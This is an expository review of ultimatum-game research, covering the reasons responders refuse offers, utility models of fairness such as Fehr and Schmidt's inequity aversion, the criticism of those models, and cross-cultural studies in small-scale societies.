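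A proposer who must choose between 8/2 and 2/8 has a reasonable excuse for choosing 8/2, since the only more generous offer leaves the proposer with 2. Responders vary in how far they accept this excuse. Cooper and Kagel report that Bolton, Brandts and Ockenfels (2005) found only 6% of responders refused 200 pesetas out of 2,000 when the proposer's alternative was to keep 200 and give 1,800. When the proposer could also have split the money equally, 41% refused.

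Bolton, Brandts and Ockenfels then replaced the equal split with a lottery that gave each player an even chance of the larger share. Again 41% refused the 200 pesetas, but only one of 32 responders refused the lottery, even though it would have left one player with nine times as much as the other. Responders seem to have treated a fair procedure much like a fair outcome.

These findings have been harder to turn into a precise rule. In *Reciprocity Models Revisited*, Hinz and Nicklisch (2015) ran twelve small games of this kind online with nearly 500 people and found that the players' behavior differed greatly from the predictions of two leading formal models of reciprocity.

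### Refusals that punish and refusals that cannot

Refusing an offer in the ordinary game both punishes the proposer and makes the players' earnings equal. Nicklisch and Wolff separated these two effects by giving responders more control. The pie was 12 euros, and a responder who refused kept either half or a quarter of the offer, depending on the session. The responder then set the proposer's earnings anywhere from zero to all the remaining money, at no further cost.

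A responder who wants equality would give the proposer as much as they kept, while one who wants to punish as harshly as possible would leave the proposer with nothing. Depending on the session, 16–17% of the 153 responders fitted the equality pattern and 18–38% fitted the punishment pattern. Fewer than 10% maximised their own money.

Another 27–47% fell in between, leaving the proposer more after a better offer but generally not the same amount as they kept. The harshest punishment would have cost them no more than a mild one, so they seem to have wanted the punishment to fit the offer. Responders also punished more harshly when refusing cost them a larger part of the offer.

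In the impunity game, a responder who refuses an offer gets nothing, but the proposer keeps their own share. Refusing costs the proposer nothing and makes the outcome more unequal, so people who refuse offers in the ultimatum game to punish the proposer or equalise the payoffs should accept them here.

In 1995, Gary Bolton and Rami Zwick tested a version of the game in which a responder who refused an offer got nothing, but the proposer still kept their own share. Proposers divided $4, choosing between an equal split and one that favoured themselves. According to Bolton and colleagues, in the last five of ten rounds proposers always chose the unequal split and responders always accepted it. Only 30% of the ordinary ultimatum games in those rounds ended that way.

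Yamagishi and colleagues (2009), in *The private rejection of unfair offers and emotional commitment*, found many more refusals in their impunity game, where responders who refused gave up their own money without reducing the proposer's. In this game, 30–40% of responders refused unfair offers, compared with 60–70% in the ultimatum game. The rate was similar in a private version, where proposers did not learn of the refusal.

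Yamagishi and colleagues argue that anger or moral disgust makes people disregard the immediate consequences of refusing, which over time commits them to behaving consistently and protects their reputation for refusing unfair deals. They argue that the emotion operates even in the private game, where no responder could have gained such a reputation.

More recent evidence goes against this explanation. In *Social preferences trump emotions in human responses to unfair offers* (2023), Buskens, Kovacic and colleagues had people play 24 ultimatum games and 24 impunity games with randomly chosen partners. Proposers offered either 50% or 20% without knowing which game they were in, so low offers were equally common in both. Responders refused 33.3% of low offers in the ultimatum game and 6.5% in the impunity game.

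Responders reported more anger about low offers in the impunity game than in the ultimatum game, though it was mild in both. If anger caused the refusals, they should have been angrier in the ultimatum game. Buskens and colleagues also measured activity in the facial muscles used for frowning. Low offers made people frown, but frowning did not predict who would refuse.

It isn't clear why Yamagishi and colleagues found so many more refusals. They had suggested that Bolton and Zwick saw few because the instructions avoided the words "accept" and "reject", but Buskens and colleagues used those words. Repetition may be part of the reason. Each of Buskens and colleagues' responders played 24 impunity games, and people may be willing to give up money once or twice, but not 24 times, for a protest that achieves nothing. Buskens and colleagues also point out that Yamagishi and colleagues used preset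 offers in some of their studies, which participants may have doubted. If both sets of figures are accurate, between about half and four-fifths of refusals disappear when refusing cannot hurt the proposer.

### Sending a message instead

Refusing is normally the only way for a responder to tell the proposer what they think. Xiao and Houser (2005), in *Emotion Expression in Human Punishment Behavior*, gave some responders a cheaper way. Sixty-two pairs played an ordinary one-shot game for $20. In another 86 pairs, the responder could also send the proposer a written message with the decision. The message could not affect the offer, which the proposer had already made.

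Responders who could not send the proposer a message refused 12 of 20 offers of 20% or less, while those who could refused 6 of 19. Most of the messages sent in reply to these low offers were angry or disapproving, including many from people who took the money. One responder wrote, "You are lucky I'm broke!"

The difference is large, but it is based on 39 decisions and was barely significant in a one-sided test (p = 0.04). It also came mainly from offers of 20%, where refusals fell from 7 of 14 without messages to 3 of 15 with them. At 10%, refusals fell only from 5 of 6 to 3 of 4.

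Writing may have calmed responders, or it may have replaced one punishment with another, since being called greedy is unpleasant. A later experiment with a prisoner's dilemma supports the second possibility. In *Communicating emotions, but not expressing them privately, reduces moral punishment* (2023), people punished less when they could tell the other player how they felt, but not when they could only express it privately. If ultimatum responders are similar, they want the proposer to know how they feel, which makes the private refusals in Yamagishi and colleagues' experiment harder to explain.

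### Impulse or self-control

Neuroscientists have tried to find out whether people refuse on impulse or need self-control to refuse. Alan Sanfey and colleagues (2003) scanned the brains of 19 people as they responded to offers to split $10. Participants believed some offers came from people and others from a computer. Low offers from people produced more activity in the anterior insula than low offers from the computer. Researchers associate this region with disgust and other unpleasant feelings, and participants with a stronger response there refused more often.

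Low offers also activated the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a region involved in planning and self-control. The insula tended to be more active than this region when participants refused a low offer, and less active when they accepted one. This suggests that people may feel an angry impulse to refuse, which self-control sometimes holds back. But a scan cannot show that activity in a region caused the decision, and the insula responds to many things besides unfairness.

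Daria Knoch and colleagues (2006) found that disrupting a brain region involved in self-control made men refuse fewer unfair offers, the opposite of what we would expect if self-control holds back refusals. The study assigned 52 men to receive either a sham treatment or magnetic pulses that reduced activity in the right or left dorsolateral prefrontal cortex. Each man then responded to offers of a share of 20 Swiss francs. The men accepted about 45% of 4-franc offers after stimulation on the right, compared with 15% after stimulation on the left and 9% after the sham treatment.

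The men in the first group still judged such offers unfair, but were less willing to act on that judgment. This suggests that people's impulse is to take the money and that the right prefrontal cortex helps them resist it. In 2011 Thomas Baumgartner, Knoch and colleagues combined the same kind of stimulation with brain scans. Stimulation on the right again made people refuse fewer unfair offers. It also weakened the connection between this region and another prefrontal area that helps people weigh what a choice is worth.

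*Power to Punish Norm Violations Affects the Neural Processes* (2015) reports brain scans of people playing the ultimatum game and the impunity game. In both games, the anterior insula was more active when people received and refused unfair offers. The dorsolateral prefrontal cortex was more active during refusals than acceptances only in the ultimatum game, where refusing punished the proposer. Insula activity may therefore reflect a reaction to the offer, while prefrontal activity may have more to do with deciding to punish.

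Knoch and colleagues' experiment is stronger evidence about causes than a brain scan, because they changed the brain activity themselves. It shows that the right prefrontal region contributes to refusing unfair offers, but not that people refuse calmly or deliberately. A person may need self-control to give up money even when they refuse out of anger.

Behavioral experiments give more support to the idea that refusal is an impulse. Veronika Grimm and Friederike Mengel reported in 2011 that responders accepted fewer than 20% of low offers when they decided immediately, but 60–80% when they had to wait about ten minutes. Inaba and colleagues also cite studies in which people who were better at resisting a tempting wrong answer to a puzzle accepted more unfair offers. These findings can be consistent with Knoch and colleagues' if the wish to punish fades quickly and people need self-control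 to give up money to act on it while it lasts.

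## Utility models of fairness and how they fit the data

People seem to refuse low offers partly because they dislike getting less than the proposer and partly because they want to punish greed. Economists have tried to express such motives as utility functions, which assign higher numbers to the outcomes a person prefers. A utility function that explains someone's refusals should also predict how that person behaves in other games.

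### A dislike of unequal payoffs

Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition and Cooperation*, proposed the best-known model of this kind. They assumed that some people care only about their own money, while others also dislike unequal payoffs, a preference known as inequity aversion. If player *i* receives *x*ᵢ and player *j* receives *x*ⱼ, player *i*'s utility is

*U*ᵢ = *x*ᵢ − αᵢ max(*x*ⱼ − *x*ᵢ, 0) − βᵢ max(*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ, 0).

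The α term applies when *i* has less than *j*, and the β term applies when *i* has more. For a selfish person, both α and β are zero. Fehr and Schmidt assumed that people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead, so α is at least as large as β. They also assumed that β is at least 0 but less than 1.

Someone who is behind will give up a dollar if this costs the other person at least (1 + α)/α dollars. This minimum is $3 when α is 0.5, $2 when α is 1, and $1.25 when α is 4. Someone who is ahead and has a β of 0.5 is indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to the other person. With a β of 1, they are willing to throw away a dollar just to reduce their lead, which is why Fehr and Schmidt excluded such values.

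Now suppose a responder is offered a share *s* of less than half. The proposer would keep 1 − *s*, so the responder would be behind by 1 − 2*s*. Refusing gives both players nothing and the responder a utility of zero. The responder therefore accepts if

*s* − α(1 − 2*s*) ≥ 0, which simplifies to *s* ≥ α/(1 + 2α).

The minimum acceptable offer is 25% for an α of 0.5, 33% for an α of 1, and 44% for an α of 4. With a pie of 10 units, a responder with an α of 1 gets a utility of 3 − 4 = −1 from an offer of 3 and refuses it, but gets 4 − 2 = 2 from an offer of 4 and accepts. The minimum stays below half however large α is. The model also implies that nobody refuses half or more, and almost nobody does.

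### What proposers should offer

A proposer whose offer of *s*, up to half, is accepted gets a utility of

(1 − *s*) − β(1 − 2*s*) = 1 − β + (2β − 1)*s*.

If β is above one half, the proposer's utility increases with *s*, so the proposer offers an equal split even to a responder who would take less. If β is below one half, it decreases with *s*, and the proposer wants to offer as little as the responder will accept. A proposer who doesn't know the responder's α has to balance the gain from a smaller offer against the higher risk of refusal.

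To illustrate this, Fehr and Schmidt assumed that 30% of people have an α of 0, 30% have 0.5, 30% have 1, and 10% have 4. The table shows the average percentage of the pie that a selfish proposer would then earn.

| Offer | Responders who accept | Selfish proposer's average earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Just above 0 | 30% | 30 |
| 25% | 60% | 45 |
| 33% | 90% | 60 |
| 44% | 100% | 56 |
| 50% | 100% | 50 |

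Even a selfish proposer should offer a third of the money. Proposers with a β between 0.235 and 0.5 should offer 44%, because they dislike being ahead enough to offer a little more to make sure the responder accepts. Fehr and Schmidt assumed that 30% of people have a β of 0, 30% have 0.25 and 40% have 0.6, which gives an average offer of 43%.

This is close to what proposers offer, but Fehr and Schmidt chose the β values to match such offers, so the agreement is not independent evidence for the model. The same numbers fit refusals poorly. One responder in ten would refuse the offer of a third, which 30% of proposers make, and nobody would refuse the other offers, so responders would refuse 3% of all offers. The 2004 meta-analysis by Oosterbeek and colleagues found that they refuse 16%. To explain the difference, one has to assume that many proposers misjudge what responders will accept.

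A variation of the game does support the model's account of proposers. *Theories of Fairness and Reciprocity* (Fehr and Schmidt, 2000) describes a 1996 experiment by Suleiman in which a refusal destroyed only part of the pie. If it destroyed 80%, for instance, refusing a 9/1 split of $10 left the proposer with $1.80 and the responder with $0.20. Proposers offered much more when a refusal destroyed more. In the model, a responder's minimum acceptable offer is the same however much a refusal destroys, because a refusal shrinks both payoffs by the same proportion. But a refusal costs the proposer less when it destroys less, so proposers with a low β can risk a smaller offer.

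### Caring about one's share of the total

In the model that Gary Bolton and Axel Ockenfels published in 2000, people care about their own money and about their share of everyone's total earnings. For a given amount of money, they are happiest when they have exactly the average. A responder may refuse an offer of 20% because refusing leaves both players with nothing, which the model treats as equal shares.

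The models usually make similar predictions for two players, but they differ in the dictator game. In Fehr and Schmidt's model, a dictator with a β above one half gives half, and one with a lower β gives nothing. About 60% of the dictators in Forsythe and colleagues' experiment gave an amount in between. Fehr and Schmidt point out that their model could allow such gifts if the dislike of being ahead grew more than proportionally with the lead.

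Bolton and Ockenfels's model allows gifts of less than half but has trouble explaining equal splits, as Cooper and Kagel point out. A dictator who is about to give half can keep a little more money with almost no discomfort from the slightly unequal split. The model therefore predicts that nobody will give exactly half, yet about 20% of Forsythe and colleagues' dictators did. Cooper and Kagel think these people are probably following a social norm in order to look fair, a motive that neither model includes.

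### Returning kindness and unkindness

Matthew Rabin's 1993 model bases fairness on what people believe about each other. A player's utility is their own money plus the product of the two players' kindness to each other. Unkindness counts as negative, and two negatives multiply to a positive, so a player gains utility by hurting someone who has been unkind. An action's kindness depends on what else the player could have done and what they expected to happen.

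Suppose a proposer offers 2 units out of 10, expecting the responder to accept. The responder could have received anything from 0 to 10, so Rabin's standard of fair treatment is the midpoint, 5. He divides the shortfall by the range of possible payoffs, which gives the proposer a kindness of (2 − 5)/10 = −0.3. Refusing leaves the proposer with nothing and lowers the responder's own kindness by 1 on the same scale. If the responder gives reciprocity a weight of ρ, refusing adds 0.3ρ to the responder's utility but gives up 2 units, so the responder refuses if ρ is more than about 6.7.

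Rabin designed his model for games in which players choose strategies without seeing each other's moves, and it has no rule for updating beliefs after a surprising offer. This can produce implausible equilibria when players move in turn. Martin Dufwenberg and Georg Kirchsteiger added such a rule in 2004. They also measured kindness in money, without dividing by the range. In the same example, the offer is 3 units below the midpoint and refusing costs the proposer 8, so the gain from refusing is 24 times the responder's weight on reciprocity.

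### Which models fit which facts

All four models can explain why people refuse low offers, but they differ in how well they explain two other facts. Responders refuse the same offer more often when the proposer could have made a fairer one, and refusals become rare when the stakes are very high.

| Model | Refusals of low offers | Effect of the proposer's alternatives | Fading at very high stakes |
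|---|---|---|---|
| Fehr and Schmidt | Yes | No | No |
| Bolton and Ockenfels | Yes | No | Yes |
| Rabin | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger | Yes | Yes | No |

Multiplying every payoff by 100 gives the responder a choice between 200 units out of 1,000 and nothing. In Fehr and Schmidt's model, the money and the gap between the players both grow 100-fold, so the responder makes the same decision as before. In Bolton and Ockenfels's model, the responder's share is still 20% but the money is worth much more, so the responder accepts once the stakes are high enough. How high they must be depends on the exact utility function, which Bolton and Ockenfels leave open.

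In Rabin's model, the gain from refusing is still 0.3ρ but the cost is now 200, so only someone with a ρ above about 667 would refuse. In Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's model, the cost grows 100-fold but the gain grows 10,000-fold, because the gain is the product of two amounts of money. Refusals should therefore become more common unless people give reciprocity less weight when more money is at stake.

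In 1999, Fehr and Schmidt listed it among the robust facts about the game that people refuse low offers even when the stakes are high. In a later experiment by Andersen and colleagues, refusals nearly disappeared at high stakes. To fit that result, α, which measures how much a player dislikes getting less than the other, would have to shrink as the stakes grow.

The models of Fehr and Schmidt and of Bolton and Ockenfels also cannot explain why responders in Falk and colleagues' experiment refused an 8/2 split much more often when the proposer could have chosen 5/5 than when the alternative was 10/0. The payoffs from accepting and refusing 8/2 were the same in both games. Fehr and Schmidt acknowledged that intentions matter but left them out because models based on beliefs are much harder to apply. They suggested that α could partly represent a reaction to intentions. If so, α would have to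 change with the proposer's alternatives, and researchers could not measure it in one game and use it in another.

The kindness models predict that responders will refuse 8/2 more often when the proposer could have chosen 5/5 than when the only alternative was 10/0, because choosing 8/2 is unkind in the first case and kind in the second. They are less able to explain why some responders refused 8/2 when the proposer had no alternative, or refused offers drawn by a computer, since nobody had been unkind to them.

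Nicklisch and Wolff found another problem with kindness models when they let responders reduce the proposer's earnings at no extra cost. In most of these models, a responder would then punish any unkind offer as harshly as possible, because harsher punishment always adds utility. Many responders instead adjusted the punishment to the offer.

### Adding a third player

Games with a third player test whether people compare themselves with everyone or only with the proposer. In a 2001 experiment by Kagel and Wolfe, which Cooper and Kagel describe, one player divided $15 among three people. The experimenters then picked one of the other two at random to accept or refuse. If that player refused, both they and the proposer got nothing, and the third player received a consolation prize of $0, $1, $3 or $12, depending on the session.

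Suppose the proposer keeps $9, offers the responder $6 and gives the third player nothing, but the third player gets a $12 prize if the responder refuses. Refusing would leave the responder with no money and $12 behind the third player, while accepting would leave the responder with $6 and only $3 behind the proposer. Fehr and Schmidt's model and Bolton and Ockenfels's model therefore both predict acceptance. Yet responders refused 20% of offers when the prize was $12 and 21% when there was no prize.

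Fehr and Schmidt's explanation of why people accept very unequal results in competitive markets relies on comparisons with everyone in the market. Assuming that responders compare themselves only with the proposer could rescue their model, but it would conflict with that explanation.

In 2005, Bereby-Meyer and Niederle had some proposers divide $10 between the responder and a third player, with nothing for themselves. Responders refused low offers less often than when the proposer was keeping the rest of the money. Models based only on payoffs predict no difference. But responders refused some offers of $3 or less even from proposers who would earn nothing whatever the responder did, so intentions cannot explain all the refusals either.

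### The dispute over Fehr and Schmidt's numbers

Fehr and Schmidt argued that the values of α and β they had chosen to fit the ultimatum game also roughly fitted behavior in several other games. Avner Shaked attacked this argument in a 2005 pamphlet, which he emailed to more than 300 game theorists. Binmore and Shaked (2010), in *Experimental economics*, built on this criticism to argue for stricter standards in the field.

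They objected that ultimatum data cannot identify a single distribution of α and β, so Fehr and Schmidt had a lot of freedom to choose one. They also complained that Fehr and Schmidt changed the distribution when explaining new data. In three later papers on contracts, Fehr and Schmidt and their coauthors replaced the four types of people with two, assuming that 60% were selfish and that 40% had an α of 2 and a β of 0.6.

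In *On Inequity Aversion*, Fehr and Schmidt (2009) replied that they had never claimed their original distribution was the only one that fit the data. They said they had used two types because the contract games were very tedious to solve with four, and that they had kept the same two types in all three papers. They added that those experiments were not meant to test the theory, and that a simple model can predict average behavior well even if many individuals depart from it.

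The two-type distribution may be adequate for studying contracts, but it does not describe the ultimatum game, which the original numbers came from. It implies that 60% of responders would accept almost nothing and the other 40% would require an offer of 40% of the pie. A selfish proposer would then earn about 60% of the pie on average with either offer, but in reality offering almost nothing is a very bad strategy.

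Binmore and Shaked preferred to explain behavior by social norms. In their view, the way an experiment is presented brings a norm to mind, and people keep following it if it leads to a Nash equilibrium. Fehr and Schmidt objected that every division of the pie is a Nash equilibrium in the ultimatum game, so this theory can explain any result unless it specifies which norm applies. The objection is fair, because a theory that makes wrong predictions is easier to improve than one that makes none.

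Eckel and Gintis (2010) also defended the model, citing many experiments that support inequity aversion. In a rejoinder, Binmore and Shaked said that neither reply had challenged any of their factual claims. They agreed that social preferences exist, but denied that Fehr and Schmidt's data supported the theory.

### Do the numbers fit the same person in different games?

Much of this dispute was about comparisons between different groups of people. In 1999, Fehr and Schmidt had themselves suggested that a better test would be to measure a person's α and β in one set of games and use them to predict what the same person does in others. Blanco, Engelmann and Normann did this with 72 students in London, 61 of whom made choices consistent enough to analyse (*A Within-Subject Analysis of Other-Regarding Preferences*, 2010).

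They calculated each student's α from the smallest offer the student would accept out of £20. To measure β, they asked students to choose between £20 for themselves with nothing for the other person and various equal payments to both. A student who is indifferent between the £20 and equal payments of *x* pounds has a β of 1 − *x*/20. If *x* is 12, β is 0.4.

The model predicted the number of equal ultimatum offers well, but it predicted poorly which students would make them. It predicted equal offers from the 33 students with a β above one half, and 29 students in total made one. But only 18 of the 33 (55%) did so, compared with 11 of the 26 students with a lower β (42%), and this difference is not statistically significant.

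The students also played a game in which every pound contributed to a common pool paid each player 70 pence. The model predicts that anyone with a β below 0.3 will contribute nothing. Of the 20 students with such a β, 13 contributed something, even though the total number of students who contributed nothing, 17, was again close to 20.

In a sequential prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, students with a higher β were more likely to return the first player's cooperation, as the model predicts, but far fewer students did so overall than it predicts. Blanco and colleagues suggest that different games bring out different motives, which are only weakly related within the same person. If so, one number can describe a group fairly well without measuring a stable trait of its members.

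### Recent estimates

*Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates* (Nunnari and Pozzi, 2022) combined 289 estimates of α and β from 40 articles. The average α was 0.467 (95% interval 0.302 to 0.642) and the average β was 0.331 (0.266 to 0.396). A responder with the average α would reject offers below about 24% of the pie. A proposer with the average β would not offer half unless lower offers were too likely to be rejected.

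These averages combine types of experiment with very different results. When the other person also made decisions, as in the ultimatum game, the unweighted mean of α was 0.63. When only one person chose between payments, it was 0.12. These values imply minimum acceptable offers of 28% and 10%. If α measured only a dislike of having less, it should not depend so much on whether the other person makes a choice. Nunnari and Pozzi think it also reflects reciprocity in games where both people act.

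The estimates also contradict Fehr and Schmidt's assumption that people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead. Among 140 pairs of estimates, α was larger than β in only 57. α and β were almost uncorrelated (0.04), and Blanco and colleagues found no correlation among their students.

People who refuse low offers are not necessarily generous when they divide the money themselves. For a responder who is behind, Fehr and Schmidt's utility function can be rewritten as (1 + α)*x*ᵢ − α*x*ⱼ, where *x*ᵢ is the responder's money and *x*ⱼ is the proposer's. The proposer's money has a negative weight, so a refusal cannot show whether the responder wants equality or is spiteful towards someone who has more.

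Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2025), in *Social preferences or moral concerns*, studied a model that combines social preferences with moral concerns. They show that people in their model refuse positive offers if and only if they have some spite. Moral concerns raise the minimum offer that a spiteful person will accept but cannot cause a refusal on their own. When they fitted the model to experimental data, they found two types of people who refuse positive offers, and the two types behaved differently in the dictator game.

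## Comparisons across societies, ages and species

Most estimates of how strongly people dislike unequal payoffs come from university students in industrial countries. This dislike may be common to all humans, or people may learn it from the society they grow up in. To find out, researchers have run the ultimatum game in other countries, in small-scale societies, with children and twins, and with chimpanzees.

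### Students in different countries

Roth, Prasnikar and colleagues (1991), in *Bargaining and Market Behavior in Jerusalem, Ljubljana, Pittsburgh, and Tokyo*, ran the same ultimatum game in all four cities, with 27 to 30 pairs in each. They also ran a market game in each country, and behavior in it was alike everywhere, so differences in translation, currency or experimenter are unlikely to explain the differences in bargaining.

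Offers were higher in Pittsburgh and Ljubljana than in Tokyo, and lowest in Jerusalem. Roth and colleagues found that responders refused no more often where offers were lower, and concluded that the groups had different ideas of what a reasonable offer was. If proposers in Jerusalem had just been greedier, responders there should have refused more often. Costa-Gomes and Zauner, in *Ultimatum bargaining behavior in Israel, Japan, Slovenia, and the United States*, fitted a utility function to the same data and found that, on average, responders in all four countries put a negative value on the proposer's earnings.

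Treating one city as a sample of a country's culture is risky. Roth and colleagues found higher offers in the United States than in Japan, but Nancy Buchan and colleagues found the opposite in 1999 when they compared students in Pennsylvania and Tokyo. To try to avoid this problem, Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen pooled 75 results from 25 countries in *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments* (2003), an earlier version of their 2004 meta-analysis. They found no significant differences in offers between regions of the world.

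For offers of the same size, responders in Asia refused about 13 percentage points more often than those in the eastern United States, though this difference was significant only at the 10% level. Responders in the western United States refused 7 points less often than those in the east. The Asian group included Papua New Guinea, where responders refused a third of all offers, and Mongolia, where they refused 5%. Using the strategy method also raised refusals by about 13 points, so a change in procedure mattered about as much as the difference between Asia and the eastern United States.

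Oosterbeek and colleagues then checked whether seven national characteristics, including individualism, trust, income and inequality, predicted offers or refusals. Only one of the 14 relationships was significant at the 5% level: proposers offered less in countries where people had more respect for authority. The estimated gap between the countries with the most and least respect for authority was about five percentage points of the pie. This result needs confirmation, because 14 independent tests would produce at least one significant result about half the time even if no real relationship existed.

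### Fifteen small-scale societies

In 1996 the anthropologist Joseph Henrich ran the game with the Machiguenga, who farm small forest clearings in the Peruvian Amazon. Their average offer was 26% of the money, and their most common offer was 15%. Responders refused only one of the 21 offers, although more than three-quarters were below 30%. Graduate students in Los Angeles offered an average of 48% under the same procedure.

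A team of field researchers ran the game in 15 small-scale societies in 12 countries to find out whether the Machiguenga were a special case. *"Economic man" in cross-cultural perspective* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2005) reports results from 564 pairs, including those in the original Machiguenga experiment. The players were anonymous to each other, played once, and divided sums worth at least a day's local wages. The table shows ten of the societies.

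| Society | Pairs | Mean offer | Offers refused | Offers of 20% or less refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamalera, Indonesia | 19 | 57% | Not tested with real offers | Not tested with real offers |
| Aché, Paraguay | 51 | 48% | 0 of 51 | 0 of 2 |
| Orma, Kenya | 56 | 44% | 2 of 56 | No such offers |
| Au, Papua New Guinea | 30 | 43% | 8 of 30 | 1 of 1 |
| Gnau, Papua New Guinea | 25 | 38% | 10 of 25 | 3 of 6 |
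| Tsimane, Bolivia | 70 | 37% | 0 of 70 | 0 of 5 |
| Mapuche, Chile | 31 | 34% | 2 of 31 | 2 of 12 |
| Hadza, Tanzania | 55 | 33% | 13 of 55 | 9 of 21 |
| Machiguenga, Peru | 21 | 26% | 1 of 21 | 1 of 10 |
| Quichua, Ecuador | 15 | 25% | 0 of 14 | 0 of 3 |

Average offers ranged from about a quarter of the pie to more than half, a much wider range than among students. The lack of refusals among the Aché is weak evidence that they would accept low offers, because they hardly ever made any. The evidence is stronger for the Tsimane and the Quichua, because about half of their offers were 30% or less and responders accepted them all. Each society had few very low offers, but together the Tsimane, Quichua, Machiguenga and Mapuche refused 3 of 30 offers of 20% or less, whereas students refuse offers of 20% about half the time.

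Henrich and colleagues calculated which offer would have earned a proposer the most in each of these societies that had enough refusals. Only the Hadza and the Sangu farmers of Tanzania made average offers close to that amount, and most of the other groups offered clearly more. Ordinary dislike of risk cannot explain the difference. Even in the least extreme case, the Shona of Zimbabwe, a proposer would have to value a 50% chance of keeping $9 out of $10 at no more than four cents for certain. The researchers also measured attitudes to risk directly among the Mapuche and the Sangu, and found that both groups liked gambling.

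The high offers are easier to explain if proposers did not know the chance of refusal and assumed the worst. The researchers resampled the responders' decisions 1,000 times and calculated the most profitable offer each time. In six groups, the actual average offer was above the highest of these 1,000 values, often only slightly. The Machiguenga, for example, offered 26% on average, and their highest calculated value was 25%. Proposers may have guessed the highest offer that anyone might refuse and offered slightly more. If so, fear of refusal can keep offers fairly high even where refusals are very rare.

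The Achuar offered an average of 43% and their neighbours, the Quichua, 25%. Fear of refusal is a less likely explanation for this difference. The two groups live in one community and often intermarry, and the experimenter paired them at random, so proposers from both faced the same chance of refusal. The two groups' proposers may have expected different things of the same responders, but different ideas of a proper offer seem at least as likely an explanation.

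Three of the societies also played the dictator game. Average gifts were 20% among the Hadza, 31% among the Orma and 32% among the Tsimane. The Tsimane gave 86% as much as they had offered in the ultimatum game, so the threat of refusal made little difference to them. The Hadza, whose responders did refuse low offers, gave 60% as much.

This fits what anthropologists know about Hadza hunter-gatherers. They share a lot of meat, but many complain about it, and hunters sometimes wait until dark to sneak meat into camp. Gossip and the threat of exclusion make them share. Aché hunters, by contrast, often leave their catch outside the camp for others to find, and the hunters give up their own share.

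### Refusing more than half

In Papua New Guinea, Au and Gnau proposers often offered the responder the larger share, and responders refused such offers about as often as they refused offers below half. A dislike of having more than the proposer would have to be implausibly strong to explain this. In Fehr and Schmidt's model, a responder who accepts 60% is ahead by 20 points, and would prefer nothing only if

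0.6 − 0.2β < 0, or β > 3.

The model assumes that β is always below 1.

Henrich and colleagues suggest that the players treated the offers as gifts. In much of Melanesia, people compete for status by giving. Someone who accepts a gift, even an unrequested one, must repay it and ranks below the giver until they do. The giver may also demand repayment at an inconvenient time or as political support. People therefore often turn down very large gifts. Nobody could collect such a debt in an anonymous game, so on this explanation the players were applying a habit or value from everyday life.

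In 2006, Donna Bahry and Rick Wilson reported similar refusals in two regions of Russia. They used the strategy method and found that many people would refuse offers of more than half. They argued that these refusals reflected ideas of fairness rather than confusion about the game. Researchers who ask only for a minimum acceptable offer will miss such refusals.

### Markets and cooperation in everyday life

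*In Search of Homo Economicus*, a 2001 summary of the project, reported that people were more generous and cooperative in societies that relied more on markets and gained more from working together. To rank the societies on market reliance and gains from cooperation, the field researchers stood in a line. Each compared the group they had studied with those studied by the people on either side, and they changed places until everyone agreed on the order.

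One ranking was for how much people's livelihood depended on cooperation outside the immediate family. The Machiguenga were near the bottom, because each family supports itself, and the Lamalera, who hunt whales in large crews, were at the top. For the other measure, the researchers averaged the ranks for buying and selling, settlement size and political complexity. In the 2005 analysis, the best-fitting equation for a society's average offer, as a percentage of the pie, was

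26.1 + 2.1 × cooperation rank + 1.2 × market rank.

The Machiguenga ranked 1 and 4.5 on the two measures, which predicted an offer of 33.6%; the actual offer was 26%. The Lamalera ranked 7 and 9, which predicted 51.6%; the actual offer was 57%. Together, the two measures accounted for 47% of the variation in average offers between societies.

This is a large share for two rough rankings to explain, but it rests on very few societies, so one unusual society can affect it a lot. The Lamalera had the highest cooperation rank and the highest offers, but their experiment also differed from the others. The experimenter used packs of cigarettes instead of money to avoid the appearance of gambling, and he showed responders offers he had invented. The Aché, who had the next-highest rank and average offer, heard the game explained by comparison with how they share the fat of hunted animals. The comparison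 may have helped them understand the game, but it may also have encouraged them to share.

The rankings were also subjective, although some evidence suggests they were not badly biased. Henrich ranked the societies by complexity knowing how they had played. An outside expert who did not know the results produced almost the same order, with a correlation of 0.9. The fitted relationship also held when the researchers swapped neighbouring societies in the rankings.

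Differences between individuals don't support a simple effect of markets. If trading teaches people to treat strangers fairly, those who trade or work for wages more should offer more than their neighbours. But wage labour was unrelated to offers in six societies, with the Orma the only clear exception. Among the Tsimane, people in villages nearer the market town did not offer more than people in remote ones. Offers did vary by village, so people may be following local norms that have little to do with their own experience of markets. The comparison also can't show whether markets encourage fairness or whether markets develop more easily in fair-minded societies.

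The experimenters had often lived with the people they studied, who might have played to please them. Henrich and colleagues found no relationship between average offers and the time an experimenter had spent in the field. They also point out that most people would expect a familiar experimenter to make players more generous, but players in most of the societies offered less than students do. Henrich himself used the same procedure with the Machiguenga, the Mapuche and the Los Angeles students and got very different results. The researchers still could not rule out that some differences came from the experimenters or from how they presented the game.

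Ken Binmore accepted the findings but not the conclusion that they refute "economic man". In a commentary on the 2005 article, he argued that inexperienced players start with whatever social norm the experiment brings to mind, and that many economists would expect their behavior to change as they learn the game. Evidence from the Orma gives some support to the claim about norms. They recognized a separate game, in which people contributed to a common fund, as a *harambee*, a village collection for projects such as schools. Richer households are supposed to give more to a harambee, and richer players gave more in that game but did not make higher ultimatum offers. A person's behavior in one game may therefore reflect the custom that the game resembles rather than how generous they are in general.

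### Later rounds with a common procedure

Henrich and colleagues dealt with some of these problems in their next round of experiments, reported in *Costly Punishment Across Human Societies* (2006), which covered 1,762 adults in 15 populations. They used the strategy method, in which responders say in advance which offers they would accept. This showed how people would respond to very low offers even where nobody made them. In every population, more people were willing to refuse as offers fell further below half, but refusal rates varied greatly between populations. In several populations, some people also refused offers above half. Societies where people punished more tended to be more generous in the dictator game.

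A society with no refusals recorded in the earlier results may therefore still contain people who would refuse a low enough offer. But the strategy method itself tends to increase refusals, so the new figures are not direct corrections of the old ones.

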